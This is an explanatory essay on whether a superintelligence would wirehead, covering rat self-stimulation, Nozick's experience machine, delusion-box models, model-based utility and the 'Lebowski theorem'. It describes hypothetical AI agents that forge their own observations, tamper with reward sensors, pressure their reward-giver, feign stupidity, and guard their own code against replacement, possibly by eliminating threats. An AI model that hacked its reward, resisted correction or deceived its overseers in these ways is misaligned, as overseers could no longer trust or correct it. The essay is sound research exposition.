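# Would a superintelligence withdraw into experience of its own making, and what would that leave for others?

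## What withdrawal means, and the ideas needed to judge it

An artificial agent withdraws when it stops pursuing goals in the outside world and optimises its own inputs or internal states instead. For example, an AI might run a greenhouse where sensors measure temperature, moisture and plant growth, and a program turns the readings into a score that the AI works to raise. If the AI gains control of the sensor software, it can feed itself perfect readings, and the score will stay at its maximum while the plants die. But its computers will still need electricity, cooling and spare parts from the outside world.

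People who write about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task, disagree about whether it would withdraw like this. According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, some expect any system that can understand and change itself to lose interest in useful work, because it can produce its own reward. Many others expect such machines to choose not to reward themselves this way. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity.

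The disagreement involves three questions that are easy to confuse. Would the agent come to prefer internal states to changes in the world? Would that preference last? How much matter, energy, territory and control over others (its footprint) would the agent still claim?

Knowing that a superintelligence would prefer to withdraw tells us very little about its footprint, as two cases in Yampolskiy's survey show. Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by rewriting its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and find it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it then met the new goal by doing nothing. The other case is a hypothetical machine that stores its reward as a number in memory and converts the matter of the universe into more memory so that the number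 can keep growing. Both machines stop doing what their designers wanted, but Eurisko wasted only a night of computing time, while the hypothetical machine would leave nothing for anyone else.

A 2026 paper uses "solipsistic superintelligence" to mean a highly capable agent that its developers trained as if the world did not react to it, not an agent that withdraws into experience of its own making.

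### The vocabulary

Reward is the number a learning agent receives as feedback on its behaviour, such as the points a game-playing program gets for clearing a level. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes so that an agent can rank them. A utility function over inputs scores what reaches the agent, so the greenhouse AI gets full marks whenever the thermometer reads 22 degrees. A utility function over world states scores the actual temperature of the air, as well as the agent can estimate it, so the agent gains nothing from a reading it knows it forged.

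Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting directly on the reward signal or its measurement, without doing what the designers meant to reward. Yampolskiy compares it to counterfeiting, which makes money without producing any goods. Formal models usually represent it with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its true observations with any it chooses. An agent can wirehead without withdrawing from the world. A counterfeiter still has to buy supplies and avoid the police, and a wireheading AI might be just as active. The stronger claim that hacking the reward is always the easiest route for a capable enough agent needs a separate argument.

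That busyness comes from instrumental goals such as survival, energy and security, which an agent wants because they help it achieve almost any other goal. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes a machine that aims only to play chess as well as possible and dismantles infrastructure and human bodies to enlarge its circuits. Some of the same reasoning applies to a machine that aims only for a pleasant sensor reading, since the reading also depends on circuits that keep running. How far it applies depends on two features of the agent's goals.

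Discounting means valuing a reward less the later it comes, by multiplying its value by a fixed factor γ for each period of delay. A reward of 1 in every period from now on is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) today. With γ = 0.9, an agent values a reward a hundred periods away at less than 0.00003 of its undiscounted value, and has next to no reason to secure its electricity that far ahead. With γ = 0.999, it values the same reward at about 0.90 of its undiscounted value, so it has a strong reason to secure that electricity.

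The other is whether utility is bounded, meaning it has a ceiling near which more resources add almost nothing. Suppose an agent's utility from x units of resources is x/(x + 1). Going from 1 unit to 99 raises it from 0.5 to 0.99, but going from 99 to 999 adds only 0.009. An agent with bounded utility might therefore use few resources, but it may still pursue the extra 0.009 if it has no other use for its effort.

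Whether a preference for internal states would last depends mostly on value drift, a change over time in what an agent pursues that its earlier self would not have endorsed. A student who takes a stimulant to pass an exam, and ten years later arranges each day around the stimulant, has drifted in this sense. Hibbard worries that AI systems may similarly come to violate their design intentions as they and humanity evolve. Goal preservation works against drift. An agent protects its present goals from change because it would achieve them less well if it came to pursue different ones. This gives an agent that cares about world states a reason to refuse any edit that would make it prefer internal states, but it also gives an agent that already prefers internal states a reason to keep that preference. Eurisko had no such protection, so Lenat moved the code that defined its goals out of its reach.

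### Rats with a lever

Much of the intuition that a capable agent would turn inward comes from experiments on rats, and the word "wirehead" goes back to the wires in their skulls. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds sent brief currents into rats' brains through implanted electrodes. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that one rat, whose electrode had missed its intended target, kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock.

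Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then put rats in a small box with a large lever that closed the circuit, so that each animal could stimulate itself. They published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the tests ran over two days. The lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for thirty minutes. The experimenters recorded the share of thirty-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once, and compared the two periods. With the electrode in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, the rats pressed frequently and regularly for as long as the current was available. At some other sites they did everything they could to avoid stimulation, and at many the current made no difference. In a 1956 passage reprinted in HedWeb's *James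 Olds*, Olds says the first rat in the lever box gave itself a pulse about every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Later experiments measured what rats would give up for the current. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour. To get the stimulation, well-fed rats would cross a floor that gave their feet more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to eat. In a later essay, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds described rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat, just enough to keep them healthy. When he offered them brain stimulation during that time, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

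The 1958 records are milder than the retellings in which rats pressed until they died. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to get their fill. An animal that pressed 1,000 times an hour when it could press for one hour a day pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it could press all day. Yampolskiy, by contrast, writes that self-stimulation completely displaced food, water, sleep and sex and led to premature death.

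Not every rat preferred the current to food and water. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested sixteen rats, first when thirsty and later when hungry, in daily half-hour sessions with one lever for water or food and another for brain stimulation. Eight rats neglected both water and food almost entirely, while the other eight kept pressing for both at stable rates. The electrode sat in the medial forebrain bundle, a main tract of the brain's reward system, in seven of the eight self-depriving rats and in none of the others. When Rossi and Stutz replayed each rat's own pattern of pulses regardless of what it did, the rats did not eat or drink less. So the current had left hunger and thirst intact, and the rats neglected food because pressing for stimulation was more rewarding.

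With more time, a rat can apparently keep pressing for stimulation and still meet its bodily needs. *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964) describes a single rat that had access to the current around the clock for twenty days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. A rat can't live twenty days without water, so it must have drunk between presses. One animal is weak evidence, but it suggests that starvation in Olds's box was partly due to the 45-minute limit.

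Stein and Ray (1959) let two rats control the strength of the current. Two levers delivered identical pulses, but each press of one raised the current slightly and each press of the other lowered it. By switching levers now and then, each rat held the current within fairly narrow bounds for hours instead of simply turning it up. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found something similar in mice that pressed for laser stimulation of cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. The mice did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do when they get full. But when the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each pulse, the mice adjusted their pace, which suggested that they were regulating the rate of stimulation. An AI that held its inputs at a set level could need far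 less than one that kept raising them.

Individuals also differ. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes an experiment in which every third pulse of laser stimulation came with a shock to the feet. Some mice quickly cut back, while others carried on despite the shocks.

Evidence from people is a reason for care in describing all this as pleasure. Olds's later essay mentions patients who received electrodes during treatment for psychosis, severe pain or Parkinson's disease, and others with cancer. They stimulated themselves, and he thought they did better than patients on drugs, though he allowed that the reports were often confused. Later research separates wanting a reward from liking it. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the medicine L-DOPA produces surges of dopamine in ordinary people without raising their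 ratings of pleasure. Such surges, according to the same paper, correlate poorly with how much people like a drug but determine how much more of it they want. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* holds that in addiction wanting grows but liking does not. A rat that compulsively presses a lever may therefore not be enjoying itself much. The argument about AI still holds, since an agent can optimise its inputs whether or not it feels anything.

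The rats are a poor guide to the footprint, however. Experimenters supplied the current, the food and the cage, and when they switched the current off, the rats could not restore it and presumably had no idea where it came from. An AI that can foresee a power cut can act before it happens.

### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick offered a contrary intuition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. A person inside would believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. If people cared only about how their lives feel from the inside, they would have no reason to refuse a lifetime in the machine. Nozick thought that most would refuse, and concluded that they also care about actually doing things, being a certain sort of person, and being in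 contact with reality. He was arguing against what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls mental statism, the view that a person's well-being depends only on her mental states. In the terms above, someone who refuses for Nozick's reasons is acting on a utility function over world states.

People might also refuse because they dislike upheaval. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Anyone who values reality for its own sake should say yes. De Brigard gave 72 American undergraduates this choice, describing the life outside as worse, better or much the same. He argued that their answers showed an aversion to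 leaving the life they knew, whether virtual or real. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that aversion to risk may also influence people's choices, and points to users of the online world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

The sample was small, and the reversed story is flawed too, because unplugging also means losing all one's friends and relatives, a good reason to stay that has little to do with inertia. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, accepts that status quo bias distorts answers to Nozick's scenario but finds the same fault in the alternatives, and ran several experiments to build a version with less of it. Attachment to the status quo probably explains part of people's refusal to plug in, but how large a part is still unclear.

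Even if people's refusal to plug into the machine were unbiased, it would be hard to infer that an AI would refuse too. A person has children, ambitions, curiosity and a fear of tanks, and any of these may outweigh the promised pleasure. Designers can build an AI with a single objective. If that objective scores the AI's inputs, the AI has no competing reason to refuse. If it scores world states, the AI will refuse even without any sentimental attachment to its present life. Nozick also told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, which was reasonable because his subject was what people value. But an AI without caretakers would have to solve that problem before it could safely plug in.

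## An agent that can falsify its own observations

The delusion box is a mathematical counterpart of Nozick's machine, and an agent can choose whether to use it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what four kinds of agent would do with the box and how their behaviour would change if they could die.

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility across them all. No real computer could run it. They used it because only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy, so its behaviour shows what an agent with a given goal would do if its intelligence didn't limit it.

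At each step the agent acts and the world produces an observation. The box applies a function d to that observation and passes the result to the agent. The agent writes d itself, as part of its action. At first d changes nothing, but the greenhouse AI could replace it with a function that turns every thermometer reading into 22 degrees. Nothing in the outside world can read the program in the box, and the agent can keep acting in the world while the box runs.

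### Which agents use the box

A reinforcement-learning agent, or reward-seeker, finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation and tries to collect as much as it can over a fixed number of future steps. With a working box, it can set every reward to 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box working, and r the average reward it expects from honest behaviour. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box works and no less than 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent gets r in a world with a working box, and Ring and Orseau generously allow it the full 1 in a world without. So the agent will use the box if

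P > rP + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest behaviour earns 0.8 per step, the agent will use the box once it is about 83 percent sure that the box works. If honest behaviour earns 0.5, 67 percent is enough. These figures are upper limits, and the real threshold may be far lower. If the box works with probability P, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with its honest reward r, trying the box is worth P + (1 − P)r. That is more than r for any P above zero, unless the agent already earns the maximum.

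Exploration can raise P close enough to 1 for the argument to hold. Suppose the agent starts out 1 percent confident that it has a box. It sends the box a program, predicts how its observations should change, and checks. If the prediction would come true by luck half the time in a world without a box, each success doubles the odds that the box exists. Nine successes in a row raise P from 0.01 to about 0.84, enough for an agent that earns a reward of 0.8 without the box, and sixteen raise it above 0.998. But an agent that never experiments with its inputs may never discover that it can control them. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough, so their result describes what a reward-seeker does after that discovery.

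The goal-seeking agent receives a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the payoff halves with every step of delay. Suppose it could use the box to forge the right observations in three steps but would need ten to actually reach the goal. If the box works with probability P, using it has an expected payoff of more than P/8, compared with 1/1,024 for reaching the goal honestly. The agent therefore uses the box even when it is unlikely to work, as long as P exceeds 1/128.

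The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes many errors before it has learned a complicated world in detail, but fewer before it has learned that it has a box. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to replace its observations of the real world with a sequence it can easily predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently. It aims to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible by some distant date, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it has forged. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It would not withdraw, but it would not necessarily be safe for others, since its goal sets no limit on what it may take apart to learn more.

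The agents that use the box differ in how much of the world they still see. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. The reward-seeker only needs to change the reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information.

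They call their results statements and arguments because not all of them have rigorous proofs. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, anticipated their argument about the reward-seeker by arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

### From reward to survival

So far the agents lose nothing by using the box, because nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau then make them mortal. In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment could read an agent's code but not change it. In this model it can do both. The agent's program is stored inside the world, and an outside processor runs whatever version is there at each step. An agent counts as dead when its code changes so that it no longer pursues its original utility.

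To see what a mortal reward-seeker would do, Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They consider a special case with two conditions:

- The only program that can replace the reward-seeker is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
- The reward-seeker can alter its reward and still receive all the information that the world produces, including the true reward.

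As long as its code is intact, an optimal reward-seeker sets the box to 1 and receives full reward. If the simpleton replaces its code, the reward drops to 0. The reward-seeker therefore receives 1 exactly when its original code is running, as the survival agent does. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, they rank every course of action the same way and behave identically. Strictly, this holds for an agent that already knows how its environment works, but Ring and Orseau find it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, and that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box could too.

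This argument depends heavily on the simpleton. If the replacement were instead a tiny program that only held the box at 1, the reward-seeker would lose no reward by giving way to it and would have no reason to defend its own code. The reward-seeker protects whatever keeps the signal high, so its intelligence is worth preserving only while the signal depends on it. In a dangerous world the signal probably depends on that intelligence, because a tiny program could not foresee a threat or respond to one.

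A reward-seeker that has withdrawn in this sense no longer cares about the outside world for its own sake, but it still has strong reason to watch that world, because anything that could alter its code could also end its reward. The model does not specify how much matter and energy the agent would need to consider itself safe.

Trying to survive can also make an agent passive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the survival agent's program for one step and then restoring it. After enough experience the agent never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. Such an agent might leave large parts of the world alone because exploring them seems too risky.

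The mortal goal-seeker faces a harder choice, because forging its observations would hide dangers it needs to see. It might pursue its goal honestly, or first find a safe state and then use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, by eliminating threats or by negotiating. All three could serve the agent equally well, but elimination would be much worse than the other two for anyone it regarded as a threat.

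### Utility that depends on the world

Three of the four agents use the box because their utility depends only on what they observe. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs. A delusion that hid their true condition would make it harder for him to look after them, so he has a reason to avoid it.

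Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent bets on the switch's position one step ahead and scores 1 for every correct bet. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch. It averages 0.875 with an accurate view, because it loses only half of its bets on resets, but 0.5 with a forged one, because it then has to guess. In the other example, the agent must match a variable that it never observes directly, and forging its observations would again make its guesses less accurate.

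An agent with this kind of utility needs good information to act well, as long as the world changes in ways it can't fully predict. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe it. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the box, though it would gain nothing from using it either.

Hibbard proved that the agent would not rewrite its utility function so that delusion became attractive, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot access its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof is a formal version of goal preservation, since the agent judges each possible rewrite by its present utility function. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he applies the same reasoning to himself. He does not become a methamphetamine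 addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

Everitt and colleagues (2016) gave a more general condition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of each change and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that evaluated the future with the utility function it would have then could switch to one that is easy to satisfy.

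### The chess player's sensor

Hibbard argued from examples. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short general proof for a simplified case in which the agent acts once and receives one reward. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The inner state s includes everything except the agent's self-delusion, such as the position on a chessboard. The delusion d describes what the agent has done to its sensor. Suppose utility depends only on the inner state. The expected utility of an action a is then

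V(a) = Σ P(s, d | a) u(s) = Σ P(s | a) u(s).

The left-hand sum runs over every combination of inner state and delusion. Since u(s) doesn't depend on d, summing the probabilities of the different delusions removes d. The agent gains nothing by changing its sensor unless the change also improves the inner state.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose the agent has a 60 percent chance of winning if it plays on and would certainly lose if it spent its time hacking the sensor instead. An agent that values the board position rates playing on at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and hacking at −1, so it plays. A reward-seeker also rates playing on at 0.2 but rates hacking at 1, because the sensor will show a win. They compare this difference to the debate over Nozick's experience machine, which only the reward-seeker would enter.

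Their proof depends on what the utility function counts as part of the world, as they show with a contrasting agent. This agent's utility function also scores world states, but it scores them by the reward that the sensor reports after any tampering. A sensor is a physical object, so "the sensor reports 1" is as much a fact about the world as "white has won". This agent therefore deludes itself just as the reward-seeker does. Everitt and Hutter also prove that if tampering can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the expected utility of an action by at most ε. When ε is small, the agent has little to gain from tampering, but it might still tamper if it would gain even less from honest work.

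An agent with no incentive to delude itself might still do so. It might damage a sensor by accident, or someone else might tamper with one. Everitt and Hutter think accidental delusion is unlikely, since delusion usually takes deliberate effort.

### When the model is wrong

The designers of a model-based agent have to describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. Hibbard imagines giving the agent a description, such as a person's name, address and photographs, to match to something in its model. He admits that the description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He replies to the worry about inaccurate models that they cause more basic trouble than wireheading, since a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

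The reply is fair for most errors, but one kind would still lead an agent to use the box. Suppose the designers of the greenhouse AI tell it to value the air temperature, and the thermometer has been right throughout its training. The AI's model might contain a single variable for both the temperature and the reading. If it later forges the reading, it will believe it has warmed the air. Hibbard's agent avoids this mistake because it experiments. It overwrites its view of the switch for a step or two, sees the old value return, and learns that something outside its sensors has kept that value. A reward-seeker would learn from the same experiments to use the box, but Hibbard's agent learns to distrust it. An agent that can forge its readings but has never tested them against the world lacks that protection.

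Another difficulty arises when designers can't write down the right utility function. A happy human being, for example, is much harder to define than a won game of chess. Designers may therefore want the agent to treat reward as evidence about what they value and to learn the utility function from it. Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent may falsify the evidence. Suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designers value a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that they value it at 1. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it takes that report at face value, it will conclude that its designers wanted it to lose, so it expects a utility of 1 and prefers losing. The agent deludes itself even though it cares about the state of the board, because it has chosen which goal the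 evidence will support.

Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe are as likely as its present beliefs about its designers' values imply. In the lost position, those beliefs give a reward of 1 only a one-third chance, but the tampered sensor would certainly report it, so the agent may not tamper. Losing is then worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. In a toy simulation with twenty states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states where the reward was not falsified.

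The remedy requires the designers to supply a set of possible utility functions and to make the agent's beliefs about reward and value agree whenever its sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably, how to extend the result to an agent that acts many times, and whether their framework captures every relevant form of wireheading. An agent could also wirehead by corrupting the source of its reward, for example by pressuring the person who gives it. The delusion box does not cover this form, in which the agent interferes with the world rather than turning inward. Hibbard addresses it in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*.

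### Why animals leave the dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar puzzle about living minds. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that all organisms act to minimise free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are. Surprise here measures improbability as −log p, where p is the probability the organism's model gives to a sensation. An empty, dark, silent room is very predictable. If animals only want to avoid surprise, why don't they find one and stay there? Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker does more or less this when it programs its box to show something monotonous.

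*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a debate between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher about why an animal that minimizes surprise would ever leave a dark, silent room. Friston answers that surprise depends on the animal's model as well as on what it senses. Suppose the model gives the dark room a probability of 1 percent and a sunlit meadow 20 percent. The room then carries about 6.6 bits of surprise and the meadow about 2.3, so the animal leaves the room. For a cave-dwelling animal that expects darkness 90 percent of the time, the room carries only 0.15 bits. Friston points out that such animals exist and do stay in the dark.

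Christopher Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this answer can explain anything. He imagines camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but calculate it differently. One finds a picture made of blobs unsurprising and does nothing. Another expects checked patterns, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third, which understands football, flees when it sees a pink elephant on the pitch. Thornton concludes that "minimise surprise" predicts little until someone specifies how the robot assigns probabilities. Friston replies that natural selection, or a designer, picks out the models that work. Andy Clark, the philosopher, accepts that creatures like us would not stay in the dark room, but doubts that the principle alone explains how we came to be such creatures.

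The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Hunger may not drive an animal out of a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction for himself: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An animal that expects to eat but isn't eating can remove the mismatch by finding food or by changing its expectation, and the second may be easier. Sun and Firestone also argue that explaining behaviour by an animal's predictions about itself is either false or trivial. If we can say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, no behaviour could count against the theory.

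Defenders gave two main replies. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body's needs have innately high precision, meaning the brain gives them great weight. An animal that firmly expects to be well fed has to eat to make the expectation come true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an organism minimises error over the long term, which leads it to explore and so to leave dark rooms. Sun and Firestone had already objected that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't obviously reduce error in the long run.

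Friston's answer shows that avoiding surprise need not lead to an empty room. It does less to rule out the delusion box, because the expectations in his theory concern sensations. Either a meal or a box that supplied the feeling of fullness would satisfy an animal that expects to feel full. In nature, an animal that chose the box would starve, so natural selection favors those that prefer the meal. An artificial agent whose designers keep it powered has not undergone that selection, so it may have no built-in tendency to prefer real outcomes to simulated ones.

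## The claim that a superintelligence would take the easiest route to reward

An agent with no built-in preference for real outcomes might take whichever route to reward is easiest. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed a half-joking "Lebowski theorem" that a superintelligent AI won't "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Handelman reposted the line from Twitter in April 2018, in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

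According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, Bach was answering a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how difficult that was and alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips, much like the Dude, the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

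The same post points to an earlier version of the joke in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel, a dull machine does what it is told, but a clever one first works out whether doing the task is easier than getting out of it. Some computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone. Lem's machines dislike work, but an AI that maximises reward has no such dislike, so "harder" in Bach's theorem has to mean that something takes longer, carries more risk or uses more resources.

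### The argument in steps

People have used the theorem to argue that we have little to fear from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its designers intended. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI acts to get as much reward as possible.
2. It can get reward by doing its task or by hacking whatever produces the reward.
3. For an AI capable of a catastrophe, hacking is quicker and more likely to succeed than any plan that would kill people or transform the planet.
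4. The AI will therefore hack its reward.
5. Once it has done so, it has no further use for the world.
6. So misaligned AI is mostly harmless.

Step 3 is plausible. Suppose an AI earns reward for every human smile its cameras count. It could cover the solar system with microscopic smiling faces, or it could send itself a false count. An AI that could rebuild the solar system could surely falsify a camera feed, and doing so would meet much less resistance.

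Step 5 is doubtful, because a hacked signal still needs power and protection. But most critics have attacked step 1.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that most advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. Omohundro's best-known example, which Yampolskiy reprints, is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it wins over its future. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory, and it could raise the count without playing. But before acting, it uses its model of the world to predict that it would then sit adding to the counter and never win another game.

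Suppose the machine expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps playing. It could instead set the counter to a billion and stop. Its utility function counts games won, so it rates the first future at 1,000 and the second at 0. It will refuse to change the counter and will try to stop anyone from making it do so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he can see that he would be more likely to kill them if he wanted to. He might be content with the change after taking the pill, but he decides by what he wants now. Yudkowsky calls it a folk theorem that, in ordinary circumstances, rational agents change themselves only in ways that preserve what they want. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, built a similar rule into his design for a self-improving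 "Gödel machine", which may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present one.

Tomasik (2014), an essayist on ethics and AI, uses a formula to explain why people would refuse a machine like Nozick's. A parent's utility might be her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1. Hers is now 0.6 and each child's is 0.8, so her utility is 1.4. The machine would raise her happiness to 1, but without her each child's would fall to 0.2, for a total of 1.2, so she stays out. For a parent who gave each child a weight of 0.2, staying out would be worth 0.92 and plugging in 1.08, so she would plug in while keeping the values she already had. An agent that preserves its goals may therefore still withdraw if those goals include enough concern for its own internal states.

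Goal preservation therefore falls far short of showing that no superintelligence would wirehead. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that when an AI hacks its counter, its designers were wrong about its goal. On their account, its goal was a high number all along, and it did the task only until it found an easier way to get one. If they are right, Bach's theorem may hold for agents whose goal is reward, but it fails for agents with other goals.

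### Must an AI know what its goal really is?

Defenders of the theorem find this reply odd. People who worry about AI usually hold that human wishes are very hard to specify, so any safeguard written into an AI's goal will probably fail. Yet they expect the chess machine to understand what winning "really" is well enough to recognize every way of cheating. If designers can convey the meaning of a win that precisely, they should also be able to convey "win at chess, but don't endanger anyone, and ask us if you're unsure". If they can't, then the machine's goal is whatever its win-counting program reports, and it has no reason to care about a truer definition that nobody gave it.

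Keeping an agent from hacking its counter is far easier than giving it a safe goal. Very few goals about the outside world are safe for people, but nearly all of them give an agent a reason to leave the counter alone. Suppose training leaves the chess machine wanting something only loosely related to victory, such as boards on which a king stands in checkmate. It might fill a planet with microscopic chessboards, but it would have no reason to falsify the count, because a number in memory isn't a chessboard. The machine only needs a goal that refers to something beyond the counter, even if that goal differs from its designers' idea of winning. A safeguard, by contrast, has to hold in every situation the machine meets, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

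However, the rejoinder does show that Omohundro's argument depends on a condition. He says the machine will refuse to cheat *if* its internal model represents chess and winning correctly. A machine that confused the count of wins with the wins themselves could cheat without realising it, like the greenhouse AI that confused the reading with the temperature.

This suggests a weaker theorem, that a superintelligence takes the easiest route to reward that it doesn't recognise as a hack. A paperclip maximiser might reason that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop work. It would then have lost interest in the world without tampering with its sensors or its utility function. Such an AI could be honest with itself if the flaw lay in its goal, which answers the objection that it would have to both know and not know that it was cheating. The weaker theorem is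 more believable than Bach's but much less reassuring, since the easiest route that an AI doesn't recognise as a hack might be the planet of chessboards.

### What reward does to a learning agent

Bach's argument starts with an agent that wants reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward doesn't generally make it want reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. This makes the robot more likely to deal with rubbish, but it doesn't automatically make the robot want the button pressed. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to put away less rubbish. A robot that wants to put rubbish away therefore has a reason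 to leave the button alone, just as Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill, has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to.

Turner allows that an agent can come to care about reward for its own sake, and much depends on what it is thinking about when the reward arrives. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought, and over time the person may come to value reward itself.

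An obvious objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the agents that get the most reward are also the best at reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as they can.

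Mathematical proofs also show that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward channel, because it is defined as a reward-maximiser. The formal results on the delusion box therefore stand, but they apply to agents defined this way and don't show that training would produce one.

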